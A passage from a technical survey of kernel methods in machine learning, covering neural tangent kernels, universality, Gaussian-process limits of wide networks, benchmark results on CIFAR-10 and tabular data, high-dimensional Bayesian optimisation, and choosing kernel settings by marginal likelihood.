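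f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩

where ∇f contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This approximation is linear in the weights, so the derivatives act as a fixed list of features. Their kernel is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; w₀), ∇f(x′; w₀)⟩

Under squared loss, training example i pushes the prediction at x at a rate proportional to (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))·k(xᵢ, x). If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the prediction converges to

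f(x; w₀) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀ lists the initial predictions at the training inputs. The second term is the minimum-norm interpolant of whatever the initial function leaves unexplained. Averaged over random starting weights, the whole expression becomes kₓᵀK⁻¹y, the kernel interpolant from earlier.

The kernel stays nearly constant because a wide network can fit the data while its weights move very little. Sutherland gives a bound for one hidden layer of N smooth units, with output weights fixed at ±1 and a suitably scaled output. If the weights move a total distance B, the error of the linear approximation at an input of length 1 is at most cB²/(2√N), where c is an upper bound on the curvature of the units. With c = 1 and B = 10, the bound is 0.5 for 10,000 units and 0.05 for a million. For ReLU units, the corresponding bound shrinks only as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as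 many units.

The result requires a particular scaling of the weights and a small learning rate. With other scalings, the kernel changes during training no matter how wide the network is. Training only the last layer gives regression with the GP kernel instead of the NTK.

### Which of these kernels are universal

On a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the distance between points is universal exactly when it gives every polynomial degree a positive eigenvalue, as described earlier. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, analyse the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks in this way. If the network has bias terms, its NTK meets this condition at any depth and is therefore universal on the sphere. Without bias terms, the NTK of a network with one hidden layer gives every odd degree from 3 upwards an eigenvalue of zero,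 so it cannot approximate the function x₁x₂x₃, for example.

A kernel that is universal on a sphere may not be universal on a solid ball. Geifman and colleagues show that when the bias terms start at zero, the NTK is the sum of two parts, one proportional to the product of the inputs' lengths and one independent of length. Every function in the RKHS is therefore affine along any ray from the origin. Such a function satisfies f(x) − 2f(2x) + f(3x) = 0, which gives a cancelling measure on any domain that contains x, 2x and 3x. One remedy is to append a constant 1 to each input, so that no two inputs lie on the same ray.

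### Depth does not enlarge the function space

For fully connected ReLU networks on the sphere, adding depth does not enlarge the NTK's RKHS, even though deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer units than shallow ones. Geifman and colleagues proved that the NTK with one hidden layer and bias terms has the same RKHS as the Laplace kernel, and that deeper networks have an RKHS at least as large. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that the deeper networks' RKHS is no larger.

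Bietti and Bach gave another proof that explains why. In d dimensions, how fast the eigenvalues for degree-m polynomials fall depends on how the kernel behaves as two inputs come together. Let s be 1 minus their dot product. For small s, the Laplace kernel is approximately 1 − c√s, and the NTK also has a √s term. Adding ReLU layers changes the coefficient of √s but not the power of s, so the eigenvalues fall like m^(−d) at every depth. The GP kernel's eigenvalues fall like m^(−d−2) at every depth, except that some degrees can be missing in the smallest networks.

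Since the eigenvalues agree up to constant factors, so do the RKHS norms. In this limit, a given target therefore has the same norm for a deep network as for a shallow one, up to a factor that does not depend on the target. The factor can still affect predictions. Geifman and colleagues found that the NTK becomes more sharply peaked with depth, like a Laplace kernel with a shorter length-scale.

Bietti and Bach tested the theory on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They trained on 50,000 images and chose the ridge penalty on 10,000 others. These are the test accuracies, where the number of layers includes the output layer:

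| Layers | MNIST, GP kernel | MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, GP kernel | Fashion-MNIST, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.60% | 98.49% | 90.75% | 90.65% |
| 3 | 98.67% | 98.53% | 90.87% | 90.62% |
| 4 | 98.66% | 98.49% | 90.89% | 90.55% |
| 5 | 98.65% | 98.46% | 90.88% | 90.50% |

Depth makes almost no difference. A Laplace kernel, which takes one line to write down, scored 98.39 and 90.38 per cent.

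The theorem covers ReLU units in fully connected layers. If the units are step functions, adding layers makes the eigenvalues of the GP kernel fall more slowly, so the RKHS grows. But gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of such a network, because the derivative of a step is zero almost everywhere. Infinitely differentiable units give eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of the degree, as with the Gaussian kernel. Bietti and Bach leave open whether depth helps in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image.

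### Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and lorries. The usual split has 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

Most of the improvement in kernels came from building in the structure of images. Geifman and colleagues took convolutional kernels without global pooling, a step that averages over all positions in the image, and replaced the usual NTK formula with Laplace, Gaussian or similar kernels on small patches. The accuracy hardly changed. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a kernel that averages over small shifts of the image, and added mirror images to the data. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the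 training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about 60% | Adlam and colleagues |
| Convolutional, no global pooling | 65–67% | Geifman and colleagues |
| Best convolutional NTK before 2019's improvements | about 78% | Li and colleagues |
| Convolutional GP kernel, local pooling and mirror images | 89% | Li and colleagues |
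| Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional design | about 90% | Adlam and colleagues |
| Network kernel, twentyfold larger training set | 91.2% | Adlam and colleagues |

The 78 per cent result was 6 to 7 points below those of the corresponding trained networks. The 89 per cent result matched that of AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. Adlam and colleagues described their 91.2 per cent as the best result for a pure kernel method at the time. These figures date from 2019 to 2023 and do not rank current methods.

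The Gaussian kernel at the bottom of the ranking is universal, while some of the better kernels probably are not. Li and colleagues show that global pooling has the same effect on the kernel as adding every shifted copy of each image to the training set. If pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one, the kernel gives an image and its shifted copies identical features, so it cannot be universal. Such a kernel cannot represent a rule that depends on where an animal is in the picture, which is an advantage when the task is to name the animal.

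### Kernels against trained networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared kernels with the networks they come from. On CIFAR-10, they used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and two eight-layer convolutional networks with 512 channels per layer, one with global pooling and one without. They trained the basic version of each network with squared loss, a small learning rate and no added regularisation. For the kernels, they solved the regression exactly and tuned the ridge penalty.

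The result depended on the architecture. The fully connected kernels beat the fully connected networks, even when the networks had a larger learning rate, weight decay or early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed the gap, which suggests the networks did worse mainly because of their random starting weights. The convolutional kernels without pooling also beat the corresponding networks in their basic form, but combining weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points to the networks and put them ahead.

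With global pooling, the trained networks outperformed the kernels at baseline. A preprocessing step that evens out the variation between pixels brought the kernels to within 1 or 2 points of the networks, but averages of several pooled networks still did significantly better than the best kernels.

In most of these tests, the GP kernel was more accurate than the NTK, even though the GP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. So in the kernel limit, training the hidden layers often made predictions slightly worse.

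Lee and colleagues found that single-precision rounding errors began to cause problems for pooled kernels at about 10,000 images. Some kernels also take a long time to compute. According to Adlam and colleagues, a Gaussian kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, whereas the Myrtle kernel takes about 300 hours.

Adlam and colleagues spread this work over many machines and trained on up to five million images from CIFAR-5m, the synthetic collection described earlier. The kernel matrix took up about 100 terabytes. The test error fell roughly as a power of the sample size over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster, with a larger power, for convolutional kernels than for fully connected ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of 64 × 64 photographs, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7 per cent.

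### Varying width at fixed capacity

Widening an ordinary network lets it represent more functions and also makes it more like a kernel model, and these effects are hard to separate. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, separated them with deep GPs. A deep GP feeds the outputs of one random GP function into another, and its width is the number of outputs in the hidden layer. If every layer uses a universal kernel, the model can approximate any continuous function at width 1, so extra width adds no capacity.

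They prove that a deep GP becomes an ordinary GP as its width goes to infinity. A case with two layers and Gaussian kernels shows how. Let k₁ be the kernel of the first layer. The second layer compares two inputs by the average squared difference between their hidden values. With many independent hidden values, this average settles at 2(1 − k₁(x, x′)), and the overall kernel becomes

exp(k₁(x, x′) − 1)

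Expanding this as a power series gives a positive multiple of k₁ plus other kernels, so the limiting kernel is also universal, but it is the same for every data set. At width 1, the hidden function is uncertain and the labels help determine it. It can stretch the input axis where the target changes quickly and compress it elsewhere. When Pleiss and Cunningham fitted a noisy step function, the width-1 model followed the jump, while wider models increasingly smoothed it.

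The posterior mean of a narrow model is a mixture of functions from many RKHSs, with weights determined by the data. At infinite width, the functions all come from a single RKHS.

They then tested six regression data sets with up to 1,000 examples each. Deep GPs usually predicted best at width 1 or 2, and Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer usually predicted best with 8 to 16 units. Adding layers while keeping the prior covariance fixed improved results on five of the six data sets, but depth made little difference in the kernel limit.

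The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers did best at widths of roughly 500 to 1,000 under a fixed amount of weight decay. On MNIST, networks with substantial weight decay did best at about 1,000 units, but those with almost no weight decay did little or no worse when made wider. Lee and colleagues generally found that wider networks did better. Greater width can also make training easier, an effect absent from the exact posteriors of the deep GPs.

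### Does the prior explain why networks generalise?

Some researchers think GP limits explain much of why networks predict well, while others think these limits omit the most important part of deep learning. Both sides accept that the relevant kernels can approximate a very wide range of functions.

Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their co-authors hold the first view. Choosing a network's weights at random makes some functions much more likely than others, and the likely ones tend to be simple. They argue that gradient descent finds a given function roughly as often as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that fit the training data. On this account, networks generalise because the prior set by random weights favours simple functions, and training mostly selects one that fits the data.

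A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds test error in terms of a prior, turns this into a number. Let P be the prior probability that a random function gets all n training labels right. For a classifier, this is its marginal likelihood. If ε is the average error rate on new inputs of random functions that fit the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1)

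The GP limit makes it possible to estimate P. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most 9.6 per cent if P is e^(−1000). If the prior treats all labellings of the sample as equally likely, P is far smaller, at 2^(−10,000), and the bound is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. A universal kernel guarantees only that P is above zero, since it gives every labelling some probability. The bound is useful when the prior favours the labels that occur.

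The general theorem behind the simplicity claim proves only that likely functions are simple, which would be true even of a model that could learn only straight lines. Critics accept this result but point out that simple functions need not be likely. To find simple rules reliably, a prior must make simple functions likely. Parity is a counterexample for fully connected networks in the kernel limit. A short program can compute it but, as noted earlier, every rotation-invariant kernel needs an enormous number of examples to learn it.

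Their other objection is that hidden units do not learn features, meaning intermediate patterns such as edges or eyes, in the infinite-width limit. In the NTK limit, training changes each hidden unit by a vanishing amount, but the output still changes because a huge number of these tiny changes add up. Conditioning the infinite-width GP on data also leaves the hidden units unchanged. Pleiss and Cunningham note that Neal himself called this aspect of the limit "disappointing".

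Fixed features matter for transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task then learns a related one from fewer examples. Suppose a network in the NTK limit has learned a function g and then trains on noise-free labels from a new target. Its kernel has not changed, so g is only a new starting point. If the new target is −g, the network has to learn a difference of −2g, even though both tasks depend on exactly the same features. Its squared error on new inputs is then four times what it would have been without the first task.

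Some combinations of many units do change in the limit, and defenders of the kernel account reply that useful features might be such combinations. But the kernel still does not change, and it determines what the network learns next. Defenders also reply that large random networks contain small subnetworks that already perform well, so good features may exist before training. But if the kernel gives these features little weight, a kernel method needs many examples to learn to use them.

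The strongest evidence for the kernel account is the kernels' performance. On CIFAR-10 the fully connected kernels did better than the trained networks, so learned features cannot have given those networks much advantage. Critics answer that agreement on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones, and data from particle physics support them. On HIGGS, a dataset of simulated collisions with 11 million training examples, Geifman and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a genuine signal above background noise. Four kernels, including the NTK, scored about 82 per cent. Earlier work had reported 81.6 per cent for a shallow network and 88.5 per cent for a deep one.

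Sutherland also cites a theorem by Yehudai and Shamir about learning a single ReLU unit. Kernel methods need an RKHS norm that grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the unit, which roughly means they need exponentially many examples, whereas gradient descent on the unit itself needs only polynomially many. Sutherland concludes that the infinite NTK cannot explain the practical success of deep learning, but still considers it a good approximation in some regimes.

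The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A finite network also has a prior over functions, which can favour simple ones without being Gaussian. Fitting the data changes the network's hidden units, as the narrow deep GPs show. The argument from simplicity could therefore hold for real networks even where the GP limit fails, but an estimate of P from that limit would then be less reliable. The failure also doesn't affect every infinite network. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied a different scaling of the weights in which the hidden features still change at infinite width.

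### Universal approximation with an untrained transformer

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, August 2026) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can be a universal approximator even if its weights are never trained. The network has a single attention layer with fixed random weights. Only the soft prompt, a list of vectors placed in front of the input, can be adjusted. Hsu and Lai prove that, with probability one over the random weights, suitable prompts make this network approximate any function in a broad class.

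The construction turns the network into a kernel method. An attention layer scores the input x against each prompt vector, takes the exponential of each score and uses the results as weights in an average. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method from the 1960s, has the same form. Given n labelled examples, it predicts the average of the labels, weighted by a Gaussian kernel:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

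In the earlier example, where the label is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, setting ℓ = 1 gives 0.62 at x = 0, 0.50 halfway between the points and 0.01 at x = 5.

Hsu and Lai make the scores match by splitting the Gaussian kernel into the same three factors as in the earlier proof that it is universal. The factor exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²) is the same for every example, so it cancels in the average. The remaining exponent, ⟨x, xᵢ⟩/ℓ² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2ℓ², is linear in x, as attention scores are. With d input variables, each prompt vector must satisfy d + 1 linear equations for the score and one more for the label. If the network's internal vectors have at least d + 2 entries, random weights allow a solution with probability one. The input also attends to itself, but adding a large constant to the other scores makes this contribution negligible.

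The network matches the estimator's accuracy. For a target of smoothness α ≤ 1 and inputs on a smooth surface of dimension D, the average squared error is at most of order n^(−2α/(2α + D)) times a power of ln n. Apart from that logarithmic factor, this is the minimax rate. The final theorem bounds the average squared error, not the sup norm error, so it is weaker than universality as defined earlier.

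Hsu and Lai checked the result on artificial data, with inputs on an ordinary sphere and noisy labels from a fixed smooth function. The prompted network's error was nearly identical to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator's. Training the weights of the same architecture without a prompt gave an error of about 1, the same as predicting zero everywhere.

"Training-free" means that no weights change. The method still needs n labelled examples, and the prompt contains one vector for each. If α = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an average squared error of 0.01 requires a prompt of 10,000 vectors when D is 2 and 10¹² vectors when D is 10.

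In this construction, all the network's information about f₀ comes from the examples in the prompt. A pretrained language model can often do a new task from a few examples or a short instruction. Universal approximation by prompting cannot explain this ability, because a transformer with random weights has that property too.

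## Kernel settings tested on optimisation and tabular tasks

The image kernels in the previous section differed in design, and some were probably not universal. Other experiments keep a universal kernel and change only its settings, such as the length-scales or the weight of each input direction. Gaussian and Matérn kernels are universal at every finite length-scale, so universality cannot explain the differences in the results. These differences can be large. With hundreds of input variables, whether a GP learns anything can depend on the length-scales at which fitting starts.

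### Optimising functions of many variables

Bayesian optimisation, described earlier in its safe form, is most useful when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, as when simulating a car design. It fits a GP to the evaluations so far, uses the GP to choose the next input, and repeats. A common rule, expected improvement, chooses the input with the largest expected gain over the best value found so far.

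For years, many researchers believed that this worked only for up to about 20 variables. For larger problems they designed other methods, such as ones that assume only a few variables matter or that search one small region at a time.

The difficulty is that distances between points grow with dimension. Two random points in a D-dimensional unit cube have an average squared distance of D/6. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 0.5, two points at that distance have a score of 0.14 when D = 6, 0.0003 when D = 24 and about 10⁻¹⁸ when D = 124. The GP then treats almost all inputs as unrelated, and its predictions return to the prior mean a short distance from each measurement.

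*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) gave each length-scale a prior that scales with √D. The most likely length-scale is about 0.2√D, which is 0.5 for 6 variables and 16 for 6,392. At this length-scale, the score at the typical distance is 0.14 for any number of variables.

The tests covered a vehicle design problem with 124 variables, two problems of tuning statistical models (180 and 388 variables) and two of controlling simulated robots (888 and 6,392 variables). The ordinary GP with the new prior came first on three of the five problems, including the largest, against competitors that included leading methods for high dimensions. A method that assumes few variables are relevant did better on the vehicle problem, and one that starts its search in a smaller subspace did better on the 888-variable robot problem.

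This comparison does not isolate the effect of the length-scale, because the competing methods differ in many other ways. Hvarfner and colleagues also fixed the GP's overall variance instead of fitting it. Xu, Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024), where they changed only the starting value of the length-scales.

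Software usually fits length-scales by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood, a measure of how well a GP explains the labels. For a Gaussian kernel, every term of this gradient contains a kernel score between two inputs. With 200 variables and ℓ = 0.5, a typical score is about 10⁻²⁹, too small to move the length-scale from its starting value in double-precision arithmetic. Matérn scores fall more slowly with distance, so the problem appears only in higher dimensions than with a Gaussian kernel.

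Xu and colleagues fitted GPs to two artificial functions of 50 to 600 variables, using 500 random inputs. The table gives the lowest number of variables at which training failed, which was the same for both functions.

| Starting length-scale | Gaussian | Matérn, ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.69 (a common software default) | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 400 | no failure |
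| √D | no failure | no failure |

The next test was Bayesian optimisation on eleven problems with 30 to 388 variables. When its length-scale started at 0.69, the Gaussian kernel did well on problems with up to 180 variables and poorly on all the larger ones. When the length-scale started at √D, it matched or nearly matched the best methods on all eleven. The Matérn kernel did the same even when starting from 0.69.

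### Good optimisation without good prediction

Longer length-scales let the GP learn from distant points, but this may not fully explain the improvement. The 6,392-variable problem allowed only about 1,000 evaluations, too few to determine even a linear function of that many variables.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attribute success on problems with around 1,000 variables to local search rather than an accurate model. Choosing the next input also requires a gradient, which vanishes far from the data when length-scales are short. Software can avoid this by adding candidates that differ from the best inputs so far in only about 20 variables. With a starting length-scale of 0.69 and no such candidates, the optimiser behaved like random search on the two robot problems. Starting from √D/10 and adding the candidates, without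 a prior on the length-scales, made it competitive with the method of Hvarfner and colleagues.

In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) turned off the nearby candidates in the method of Hvarfner and colleagues and found no loss of performance. They also found that restricting the search to a small region did not help. They suggest that long length-scales and a numerically stable version of expected improvement already provide usable gradients.

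A non-universal kernel can perform just as well. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, used a linear kernel, whose RKHS contains only linear functions plus a constant. The standard version performed badly on many problems because a linear model always predicts the best values at the edge of the search space, so they first mapped the inputs onto a sphere. For D variables, the resulting model has only D + 1 features besides the constant, yet it matched the best methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables. Adding polynomial terms up to degree five made almost no difference.

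After training on 400 evenly spread points, the Gaussian kernel generally had a lower test error than either linear model. When the training and test points came from an optimisation run, all three models predicted about equally well, possibly because the optimiser mostly samples small regions, where a linear function is a good approximation. A model that works better for optimisation may therefore have a higher test error on random inputs, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about generalisation.

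### Learning which directions matter

Tables of data, such as house prices with the features of each house, provide a more direct test, because the goal is to predict labels for new rows. Kernels with a single length-scale give every direction the same weight, which is costly when only a few directions matter. The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and co-authors developed, learns the weights by repeating three steps:

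1. Fit kernel ridge regression to the training data, giving a function f̂.
2. Calculate the gradient of f̂ at each training input and form the matrix M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f̂(xᵢ)∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Multiply the original inputs by the square root of M, and fit again.

M is large in directions where f̂ changes quickly. If f̂ has a typical slope of 3 along one input and 0.03 along another, then in a version that uses only the diagonal of M, the second input's length-scale is 100 times the first's. If M is invertible, distinct inputs stay distinct and the kernel stays universal. But the first fit uses the ordinary kernel, so it must already capture some effect of the relevant directions.

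An early version of the work, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), tested the method on 121 classification tasks. It outperformed 179 earlier methods, a fixed Laplace kernel and the neural tangent kernel. The Laplace comparison isolates the effect of learning directions, because the fixed kernel is the same method without that step. The fixed kernel's error was generally higher on the larger data sets.

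Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, extended the method. Their version, xRFM, also tunes the shape of the kernel and can treat each column separately. It splits data sets with more than 60,000 examples into parts and learns different directions for each part. They tested it on TALENT, a collection of 300 data sets. These are results from its 100 regression tasks, where the error is a geometric average of root-mean-square errors, each divided by the standard deviation of the labels:

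| Method | Average rank | Error |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 4.7 | 0.311 |
| TabPFN-v2 (pretrained network) | 6.6 | 0.323 |
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | 7.8 | 0.336 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 10.6 | 0.355 |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 12.3 | 0.373 |
| Random forest | 13.3 | 0.389 |

xRFM's error is 17 per cent lower than the fixed kernel's. Both kernel methods are universal, but learned directions are only one of several differences between them. The comparison with TabPFN-v2 is not quite even, because the benchmark's code gave that model at most 10,000 training examples per data set. On classification, xRFM was competitive but not first.

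TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a network that is pretrained on many other data sets and then predicts new rows directly from a table's labelled rows. These models have improved quickly since the xRFM tests. The main benchmark for comparing them is TabArena, which is continually updated. *TabArena* (2025) selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91 per cent.

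In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developers, compared TabPFN-3 with xRFM and other models on TabArena. The strongest version of TabPFN-3 led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of at least 76 per cent. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten contained only foundation models and systems that automatically combine many models. Learning directions made kernels much more competitive, but no kernel method on its own now ranks among the best on this benchmark.

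### Choosing settings by marginal likelihood

Since settings matter so much, one needs a way to choose them from the training data. For GPs the usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior and the noise model together assign to the observed labels. Its logarithm is

−½yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) ln 2π

The first term is higher when the labels are plausible under the kernel. The second, often called the complexity penalty, is lower for kernels that treat the inputs as nearly unrelated and so spread their probability over many possible labellings. The criterion is popular because it uses every label, needs no validation set and has a gradient, so software can fit hundreds of length-scales at once. (For classifiers, the same quantity gave the bound on the error of wide networks in the previous section.)

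The earlier example had labels 1 and 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and a noise variance of 0.1. For a Gaussian kernel, the marginal likelihood is highest at ℓ = 0.67:

| Length-scale | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Marginal likelihood | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0.092 | 0.00 |
| 0.67 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.092 | 0.53 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| 10 | −2.50 | 0.76 | 0.028 | 0.48 |

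The criterion counts against ℓ = 10 but hardly distinguishes between 0.1 and 0.67, although their predictions halfway between the points are completely different.

More data usually improve estimates of kernel settings, but the number of settings matters too. Papenmeier and colleagues generated functions with a true length-scale of 1 and fitted a separate length-scale for each variable. With few measurements, the estimates varied much more for 50 variables than for 10. A prior concentrated near 1/3 made the estimates stable, but they were wrong. With 50 variables, they stayed near the prior's peak even after 1,000 measurements.

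### Deep kernels can overfit the criterion

Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs, giving k(g(x), g(x′)). The network's weights become settings of the combined kernel, which may therefore have thousands or millions of settings. If the network gives two different inputs the same output, the combined kernel is no longer universal. Practitioners usually fit all the weights by maximising the marginal likelihood, hoping that its complexity penalty will prevent overfitting.

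Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed that a fitted deep kernel model can overfit, sometimes more severely than an ordinary neural network trained on the same task.

The formula helps explain why. If the fitting procedure can multiply the kernel and the noise variance by a common factor, the best factor always makes the data-fit term −n/2, whatever the other settings. The marginal likelihood can then rise only through the complexity term, and one way to raise it is to make the inputs more strongly correlated. A flexible network can do this for all the training inputs while still fitting their labels. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) describes this as correlating all the data points, including those that should be unrelated. The complexity term therefore does not reveal this problem, and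 *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) notes that such a model can overfit while its measured complexity looks low.

Averaging over many plausible networks instead of choosing one can avoid the problem, and training on small random batches reduces it. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov (2025) point out that there are many ways to train a deep kernel, such as training the network first and then freezing it. This is a good defence of deep kernels, but it does not make the marginal likelihood a safe criterion for fitting all the weights of a large network.

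### Marginal likelihood and test error

The marginal likelihood can also mislead when a model has few settings, because it does not measure test error. It is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the labels when it predicts the first from the prior alone and each later label from the ones before it. A model that predicts the first few labels badly can therefore have a low marginal likelihood and still predict well after seeing the whole sample.

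Suppose the unknown function is constant and the noise variance is 0.1. One GP assigns the constant a prior variance of 1, and another assigns it one million. After ten labels with an average of 1, they predict 0.99 and 1.00. But the first model's marginal likelihood is about 600 times as high, because the second model's prior probability is spread over a much wider range of values.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) shows that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance on new data. Choosing settings by it can lead to underfitting as well as overfitting. As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions of the first few labels. In the example, if the first label is 1, leaving out that one prediction reduces the ratio between the two models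 from about 600 to 1.002. They found that the conditional version agrees better with test performance and is useful for deep kernels.

Cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the data, fits the model to the rest and measures the error on the held-out part. It can use the same measure of error as the final task and does not require a correct prior or noise model. However, repeated fitting takes more computation, and the error estimates are noisy. In the two-point example, leaving out one label at a time gives an average squared error of 0.50 for ℓ = 0.1 and 0.65 for ℓ = 1. Cross-validation therefore favours ℓ = 0.1, at which the neighbouring point has essentially no effect on the prediction. Two labels are too few for either criterion to be reliable.

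People usually try a limited number of combinations of settings in cross-validation, which suits a model with few settings better than a deep kernel. Testing very many combinations can also overfit the held-out data, since some will do well by luck. TabArena guards against this with nested cross-validation, which *Position* (2026) describes in a review of benchmark evidence. Nested cross-validation uses an inner set of splits to choose the settings and an outer set to measure the error on data not used to choose them.

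### How far benchmark results carry

A single benchmark can refute a general claim. For example, if ordinary GPs succeed on several problems with hundreds of variables, the belief that they fail above 20 is false. Changing one setting at a time, such as the starting length-scale, can also show what causes a difference in performance on the problems tested. Predicting which method will be best on a new problem is much harder.

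Methods can rank differently on two benchmarks even when the data sets are the same. xRFM came first for regression on TALENT, but was only among the top three on TabArena-Lite, a version of TabArena that takes less compute to run. Beaglehole and colleagues checked whether the choice of data sets explained this. On the TALENT data sets that also appear in TabArena, xRFM still came first under TALENT's procedure. They suggest that the tuning method, the use of cross-validation and stronger competitors could account for the difference.

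In the BO-Arena tests of Bayesian optimisation, the algorithms ranked in nearly the same order on all six main problems, but a different algorithm won by a wide margin on each of three artificial functions. Papenmeier and colleagues found that even the standard problems are simpler than they look. In the vehicle problem, only about 31 of the 124 variables had much effect on the result, and the best designs set most of the others to their highest or lowest allowed value. Such a problem favours models with long length-scales.

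Comparisons also depend on how well researchers implement the competing methods. The BO-Arena paper identifies recent studies that left out the method of Hvarfner and colleagues or used versions that performed noticeably worse than the original. It also re-examines a 2024 study that found Bayesian neural networks promising for high-dimensional problems. The GP software used in that study has since improved, and the updated GP performed at least as well as infinitely wide Bayesian networks on all six problems.

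The number of data sets also limits precision. In the November 2026 ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the leading model has a rating of 1,957 and TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859, but their uncertainty intervals overlap. Both ratings are for small and medium-sized tables whose rows are independent draws from one distribution, so they do not measure how either model would perform on next year's data if the distribution changes.
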